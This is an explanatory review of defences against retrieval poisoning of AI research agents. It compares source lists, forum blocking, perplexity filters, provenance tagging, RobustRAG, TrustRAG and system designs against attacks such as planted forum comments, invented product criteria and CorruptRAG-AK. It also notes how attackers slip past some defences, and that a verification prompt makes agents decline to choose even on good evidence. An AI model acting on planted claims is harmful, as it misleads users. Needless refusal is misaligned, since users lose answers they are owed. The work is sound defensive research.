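Permission limits can stop a deceived agent from publishing software or leaking a password, but not from giving a wrong answer. Source vetting tries to prevent wrong answers by deciding in advance which sources an agent may read and how far to trust each. Retrieval verification checks retrieved claims against other evidence before the agent relies on them. Both have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, such as lost sources, withheld answers or extra computing. A defence that halves an attack's success rate may not be worth using if it also spoils many ordinary answers.

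### Lists and reputations

The strictest form of vetting is to limit an agent to a list of approved sources. A company whose assistant answers questions about travel expenses can restrict it to the finance department's documents, so an attacker would need write access to those. Such a list is much harder to make for open-ended research, because nobody can list in advance every site that might explain how to cancel an internet contract. An approved site can also contain bad information. Any sensible list for a coding agent would include software vendors' documentation, but that documentation sometimes names packages that a stranger can claim. The agent still has to check who owns a package.

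Reputation scores are more flexible. Luo and colleagues describe AuthRank, a 2025 system for security threat reports. It scores sources by the links between them, much as Google's PageRank scores web pages, and relies on high-scoring sources being hard to corrupt. That is a poor assumption for a popular forum thread, where a stranger's comment benefits from the page's reputation.

Another approach is to judge a source by how easily an outsider could add text to it. A 2025 study by Mochizuki and colleagues found that 7% to 30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited in their searches were easy to modify. The two measures can give opposite results for the same site. Reddit, for example, is widely cited, but almost anyone can post there.

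### The cost of blocking forums

The simplest defense against planted comments is to stop agents from reading pages that the public can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested this on Co-STORM by running all 176 questions with and without a block on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. Their attack used only pages on such platforms, so the block stops it completely.

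The block reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2 and the number of citations per report from 14.9 to 12.9. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the lost pages. A small language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. Source diversity, measured by how much the sources' texts differ in meaning, fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

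The researchers conclude that blocking degrades reports, but these differences are very small. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and that the diversity measure misses much of what makes forum posts distinctive, such as first-hand experience. That may be true, since a report on cancelling a contract can read well even if it omits the one trick that customers have found to work. But in that case the harm from blocking is unknown and has not been shown to be large. It may also be greater for a system such as OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question.

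A block list also misses editable sites that nobody thought to put on it, and ordinary sites that an attacker has taken over.

### Filters for text and finished reports

A less drastic option is to keep the forums and remove suspicious passages. A language model could judge each passage with one extra call. The Cornell researchers calculated that screening only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted passages this screening would catch.

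The researchers did test filters that need less computation, based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words that have very high perplexity. They compared 300 forum extracts containing planted text with 300 clean ones of similar length. The planted text made the extracts slightly less surprising, because a language model had written it in smooth prose. A filter that removes surprising text would therefore tend to discard honest, untidy posts and keep the planted advertisements.

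Reversing the filter would help only a little. Given one clean and one poisoned extract, the best of the three methods would identify the poisoned one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study, *SCI-Defense*, in which perplexity filters, safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the persuasive rewriting they were tested on.

The finished report is the last place to catch the problem. The Cornell researchers compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with each other, but they answered different questions, so they would be expected to differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, a user would probably struggle to spot the poisoning,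 because a poisoned report differs from a clean one by perhaps a sentence and the user has no clean copy to compare it with.

### Four defences against an invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tested four defences against agenda seeding, in which planted pages lead an agent to compare products on an invented criterion. The table combines results for Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each figure is based on 160 runs. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model processes and generates, and their number largely determines the cost of a run.

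| Defence | Correct product chosen, no attack | Attacker's product chosen | Correct product chosen under attack | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 10,400 |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 17,600 |
| Anchoring to the question | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 10,500 |

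Injection detection used a model to find and discard pages that try to give an AI commands. It reduced the success rate of an attack that relied on commands from 3.1% to zero. It had no effect on agenda seeding, which didn't use commands, but still increased the token count by 69%.

Anchoring discards follow-up searches that stray too far in meaning from the user's question. It reduced the share of runs in which the agent searched for the invented criterion from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the attacker's product won just as often. Searches for the criterion were usually less similar to the original question than normal follow-up searches were, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The chosen threshold removed 39% of the searches for the criterion and 9% of normal ones. In many runs, the agent had also found the relevant pages in its first round, before anchoring applied.

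Anchoring did much better in the FORGE experiments on false research narratives, where it cut contamination from 38.5% to 18.3% on ten questions. This is possibly because a false narrative can draw the agent into a different subject, such as a rival approach to nuclear fusion, while a new criterion for judging power stations keeps the agent on the same subject.

The verification prompt told the agent to cross-check its sources and to distrust measures that only a few of them mention. It more than halved the attack's success rate and, in a smaller test of 20 runs, reduced the rate against Kimi-K3 from 30% to zero. But it also made the agents less likely to rely on good evidence. They named no top choice in 12.5% of the runs without an attack and 22.5% of those with one.

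Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an attacker has planted pages for 1% of 10,000 questions. At the measured rates, the prompt would prevent about 11 recommendations of the attacker's product and lose about 1,370 correct ones. Most of the lost answers would be replaced by refusals to choose rather than by wrong choices. This tradeoff might be acceptable for medical advice, but probably not for questions about robot vacuums.

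### Recording where an idea came from

Provenance is a record of where content came from and who could have changed it. Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging, in which the agent records how it found each page. If the agent searches for a term that only one site has mentioned so far, it labels the pages that the search returns, and it is not allowed to let a criterion supported only by labelled pages decide the result. These pages are weak evidence that the term matters, because any page returned by a search for an unusual term is likely to use it.

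Tagging did not change results in runs without an attack and added almost no overhead. In the 160 attacked runs, it reduced wins for the attacker's product from 32 to 24. The label appeared in only 21% of attacked runs, so tagging could not help in most of them. Agents often found the planted pages through ordinary searches, which don't trigger the label.

An attacker can also get around the label. When Luo and colleagues put the invented criterion on two sites instead of one, tagging reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference of two runs. The two domains passed as independent sources. The researchers suggest checking links between publishers, the editing history of pages and the date a claim first appeared, but they have not tested these checks.

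### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also accept that some bad passages will get through and limit how much each can influence the answer. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, was the first such defence with a mathematical guarantee. It works in three steps:

1. The system retrieves a fixed number of passages, ten by default.
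2. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others. If a passage is no help, the model answers that it doesn't know.
3. The system combines the separate answers in a way that gives each one limited influence.

Because the model answers from each passage separately, a corrupted passage can spoil only its own answer. In an ordinary system, all ten passages share one context window, so one persuasive passage can affect how the model reads the other nine.

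For multiple-choice questions, the last step is a simple vote. Let *b* be the largest number of bad passages that an attacker can get into the results. Count the votes from the genuine passages that remain. If

lead of the winning answer over the runner-up > b

then the winner can't change, whatever the attacker writes. At most, the attacker can add *b* votes to the runner-up. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence.

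Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Monday" and "it's closed on Mondays." One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It then asks the model to answer the question from the frequent keywords alone, so the planted text never reaches the final step. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when given each passage separately.

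### Ten passages, with three or six corrupted

Suppose a user asks which day a café is closed. The right answer is Monday, but an attacker wants the system to answer Tuesday. The system retrieves ten passages and takes a vote.

| What the system retrieves | Votes for Monday | Votes for Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 corrupted, 7 genuine and all clear | 7 | 3 | Monday |
| 3 corrupted, 7 genuine but mixed | 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Tie |
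| 6 corrupted, 4 genuine and all clear | 4 | 6 | Tuesday |

In the first row, Monday leads by seven among the genuine passages, so three corrupted passages can't change the result. In the second row, four genuine passages support Monday, one old review supports Tuesday, and two don't mention closing days. Monday leads by only three, so three corrupted passages can force a tie, even though seven of the ten passages are genuine.

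The guarantee therefore holds only if the genuine passages that answer the question outnumber the bad ones, since passages that don't answer it aren't counted. An invented criterion that no honest page mentions is accepted because no genuine passage counts against it.

With six corrupted passages, the vote gives the wrong answer even though every genuine passage is clear. Xiang and colleagues point out that a person who had only these passages couldn't do any better. If all six came from one person with six websites, a system that counted people instead of passages would get four votes to one for Monday. But it would have to identify who was behind each site, which the attacker has reason to hide.

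Counting origins could also reduce the number of votes for the correct answer. If all four genuine passages copied the opening hours from the café's own website, they would count as one source, and the vote would be tied. A simple majority works only if errors are more or less independent, and copying makes them dependent even when no one means harm.

The keyword version may need fewer bad passages. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues let a keyword reach the final step if it appeared in at least two of ten answers. This threshold stops a single planted passage, but three that agree would get "Tuesday" through, and the model would then have to choose between "Monday" and "Tuesday" without a count of how often each appeared. A higher threshold would keep "Tuesday" out but would also remove more correct keywords.

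### The guarantee in practice

Xiang and colleagues mainly tested one bad passage in ten, with small models from 2023. On 100 short-answer questions about the news, Mistral-7B with ordinary retrieval was right 69% of the time. One planted false passage reduced this to 16%, and 80% of the answers contained the attacker's claim. With the keyword version, accuracy was 71% without the attack. Under attack, it was 72%, and 15% of the answers contained the attacker's claim.

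The guarantee covered only 38% of these questions. This is the worst case over everything an attacker could write, whereas accuracy was 72% against one known attack. Accuracy against a cleverer attack could lie anywhere between the two. For multiple-choice questions, where the system can use a plain vote, accuracy was 81% without an attack and the guarantee covered 71%.

Researchers need the right answer and a clean set of passages to work out whether the guarantee covers a question. Users have neither, so they can't tell whether a particular answer is protected.

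The defence took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also lowered the quality of longer answers. When writing biographies, Mistral-7B's score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 with the keyword version and to 71.2 with one of the word-by-word versions. Letting the model read passages in groups of three restored some lost accuracy on short answers, but one bad passage then spoils its whole group.

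RobustRAG also struggles when no single passage contains the answer. If one page names a restaurant's chef and another gives the chef's birthplace, a model that reads them separately can't work out where the restaurant's chef was born. Luo and colleagues add that the guarantee covers only one round of retrieval, so it doesn't extend to a research agent whose first results determine what it searches for next.

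### Using contradictions and search rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) changes how the system combines the separate answers. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 comparisons for ten passages. The system then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives only those to the model that writes the final answer.

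If two sets are equally large, the system prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. This could break the tie in the café example, where the four passages for Monday and the four for Tuesday are each compatible with the two that don't mention closing days, giving two sets of six. If the top search result says Monday, the system keeps the Monday set. Shen and colleagues use rank because they reason that search engines have spent two decades making their top results hard to manipulate.

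Their theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most one fifth of the passages and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance that a bad passage survives shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows. The conditions are strict when there are few passages. With eight genuine passages out of ten, the theorem allows the checker to wrongly report a contradiction in at most about 6% of pairs of good answers. The model that Shen and colleagues used is wrong about 9% of the time on a standard test. That test isn't quite the same task, but the margin is thin.

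The method has two weaknesses against the attacks in the Cornell and Peking University studies. A comment on a popular thread gets the thread's high rank, so using rank could help the attacker. No honest page mentions an invented criterion, so pages that promote it contradict nothing and could stay in the consistent set.

Like RobustRAG, *RAGSentinel* (2026) and *GuardRAG* (2026) try to clean up search results after retrieval. *RAGSentinel* aims for a certified consensus among the retrieved texts and passes only trusted ones to the model, while *GuardRAG* filters out malicious passages.

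### Seven defences against the same attacks

The creators of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on, so independent comparisons are valuable. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences, using GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts per question. The table shows results on Natural Questions for two of the attacks, PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG-AK, whose planted text also casts doubt on sources that disagree with it.

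| Defence | PoisonedRAG: false answers | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | CorruptRAG-AK: false answers | CorruptRAG-AK: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 27% | 88% | 4% |
| Rewording the question | 62% | 25% | 83% | 4% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% | 27% | 89% | 4% |
| InstructRAG: the model explains its reasoning | 57% | 39% | 62% | 37% |
| AstuteRAG: the model also uses its own knowledge | 58% | 39% | 69% | 23% |
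| RobustRAG | 31% | 43% | 26% | 46% |
| TrustRAG: groups and filters passages | 5% | 68% | 4% | 70% |

The test was very hard for RobustRAG. Given these attacks' high retrieval scores, planted texts must have filled nearly all five retrieval slots, leaving no majority of clean texts. RobustRAG still halved PoisonedRAG's success rate and cut CorruptRAG-AK's by more than two-thirds, but fewer than half of its answers were correct.

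TrustRAG did far better. Since the model had almost no genuine passages to read, many of the correct answers probably came from its training. That works for Natural Questions, which are mostly about well-known facts in Wikipedia. It would help much less with a new security flaw or a company's internal rules, which the model knows nothing about.

The ranking of defences changes with the type of attack. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG stopped nearly all attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, but one such attack succeeded against RobustRAG 53% of the time.

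Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tried adding correct texts to the collection. In the original version of Natural Questions, most searches returned only one correct text. With no other defence, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% in the original version to 3% in the most heavily expanded one, and CorruptRAG-AK's fell from 88% to 20%. Nobody can do this for the whole web, but a company can do it for its own documents by covering important rules in several places. It then has to update all of them when a rule changes.

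### The design of the system

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared four ways of building a retrieval system, all running on GPT-5-mini. The study used 921 questions from Natural Questions and planted one false passage for each. One version of the passage only stated the false answer, and the other used CorruptRAG-AK. The attack rates in the table cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which the false passage reached it.

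| Design | Correct, no attack | False answers, plain passage | False answers, CorruptRAG-AK | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, ten passages | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6.4 seconds |
| Agent that can search again | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11.0 seconds |
| One model per passage, then a debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% | Not given |
| Recursive reading of whole articles | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% | 79.5 seconds |

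Letting the agent search again looks like the best tradeoff. It kept the simple system's accuracy, took less than five seconds longer, and cut the plain passage's success rate by more than two-thirds. It was much less effective against the more persuasive text. When the agent gave a false answer, it repeated that text's language about unreliable sources 63% of the time, compared with 34% for the simple system. Searching again seems to have given the agent more material to justify a wrong answer.

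The debate is the closest of the four to RobustRAG, since each model starts with a single passage. But the models then read each other's answers, so a persuasive false claim can spread among them. The system also failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions when there was no attack. Korn warns that several differences between his version and the original design may explain part of this failure. The debate also took 259 of the experiment's roughly 359 hours of computing.

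Korn required only that at least one of the ten passages contain the right answer. For many questions, the passages given to eight of the nine honest models may have been no help, leaving closer to one informed model than nine to outvote the deceived one.

The recursive design was by far the most resistant to CorruptRAG-AK, although it did no better than the searching agent against the plain passage. It typically worked through about 2,600 passages by writing small programs to search and compare them. Its resistance may come from this comparison or from having so much unpoisoned text around the false passage, and Korn's experiment can't separate the two explanations.

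Reading more also increases exposure to false passages. The recursive system had the plain false passage in its material for about 94% of questions, while the searching agent's first search found it for about 62%. Over all 921 questions, the recursive system gave the false answer 18.7% of the time and the agent 11.4%. The agent, which is cheaper to run, was therefore safer against ordinary errors and outdated pages. The recursive system was safer against CorruptRAG-AK, whose passage nearly always reached both systems.

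### Evidence that the attacker can't write

Most of these methods compare retrieved texts with each other, so they can fail when the attacker controls enough of those texts. Evidence from outside those texts avoids this problem. In the *Oracle Poisoning* experiments, for example, agents rarely trusted the false database once they could search the program's real source code. A restaurant's booking system or a test run of a program could also provide such evidence. But it doesn't exist for many questions, including most about which product is best.

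Checking citations offers limited protection against planted pages. A citation checker can confirm that a page supports a sentence in the report, but a planted page does support the false claim that the agent took from it. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching cited pages again from a different location, which could reveal sites that show agents special text but would not expose a false comment that everyone can see.

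Agents could also be trained to handle false evidence, but little of the work in the Peking University survey has tried this. Of the 14 studies in the survey that test a defence, eight use prompts, detectors or filters, two train the agent, and only one uses source credibility. The training methods that Luo and colleagues describe aim to prevent harmful answers and leaks of private information. Hardly any of the 14 studies tested an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, so the defences' success rates are probably optimistic.

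The table below brings the defences together. The figures come from different attacks and models, so they don't rank the defences against each other.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it stops | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Someone can name the useful sources in advance | Pages from unknown sites | Coverage and upkeep | False text on an approved site |
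| Blocking editable platforms | Planted text is on a listed platform | All comments on those platforms | 18% fewer pages and a slightly lower report grade in one system | Unlisted or hacked sites |
| Reputation scores | Respected sources are hard to corrupt | New and obscure sites | Good but little-known sources | Comments on popular pages |
| Perplexity filter | Planted text reads strangely | Garbled text | Honest but untidy posts | Fluent text |
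| Injection detection | The attack contains a command | Hidden commands | 69% more tokens | False claims without commands |
| Anchoring to the question | Harmful searches stray from the subject | Some false research narratives | About 9% of normal follow-up searches | Planted ideas that stay on the subject |
| Verification prompt | The model can recognise weak support | Over half of successful agenda seeding | Correct choices fall from 100% to 86% without an attack | Agents refuse to choose, even when the evidence is good |
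| Provenance tagging | The planted idea starts on one site | A quarter of successful agenda seeding | Almost nothing | A second planted site |
| RobustRAG | Useful genuine passages outnumber bad ones | A limited number of bad passages | 1.16 to 3.65 times the time, and weaker long answers | Coordinated majorities and questions that need several passages |
| ReliabilityRAG | Bad passages are few and contradict good ones | A contradicting minority | A separate answer per passage and a check of every pair | Claims that no honest page disputes |
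| TrustRAG | Filtering works, and the model probably knows the subject | Nearly all false answers on Natural Questions | Extra processing of the passages | Probably new or private facts |
| More correct texts | The owner controls the collection | Most false answers, even from CorruptRAG-AK | Writing and updating the texts | The open web |
| Agent that can search again | Further searches find better evidence | Most plain false passages | 11.0 seconds instead of 6.4 | Text that discredits other sources |
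| Recursive reading | Honest text on the subject is plentiful | About three-quarters of CorruptRAG-AK attacks | 79.5 seconds instead of 6.4 | Greater exposure to ordinary errors |
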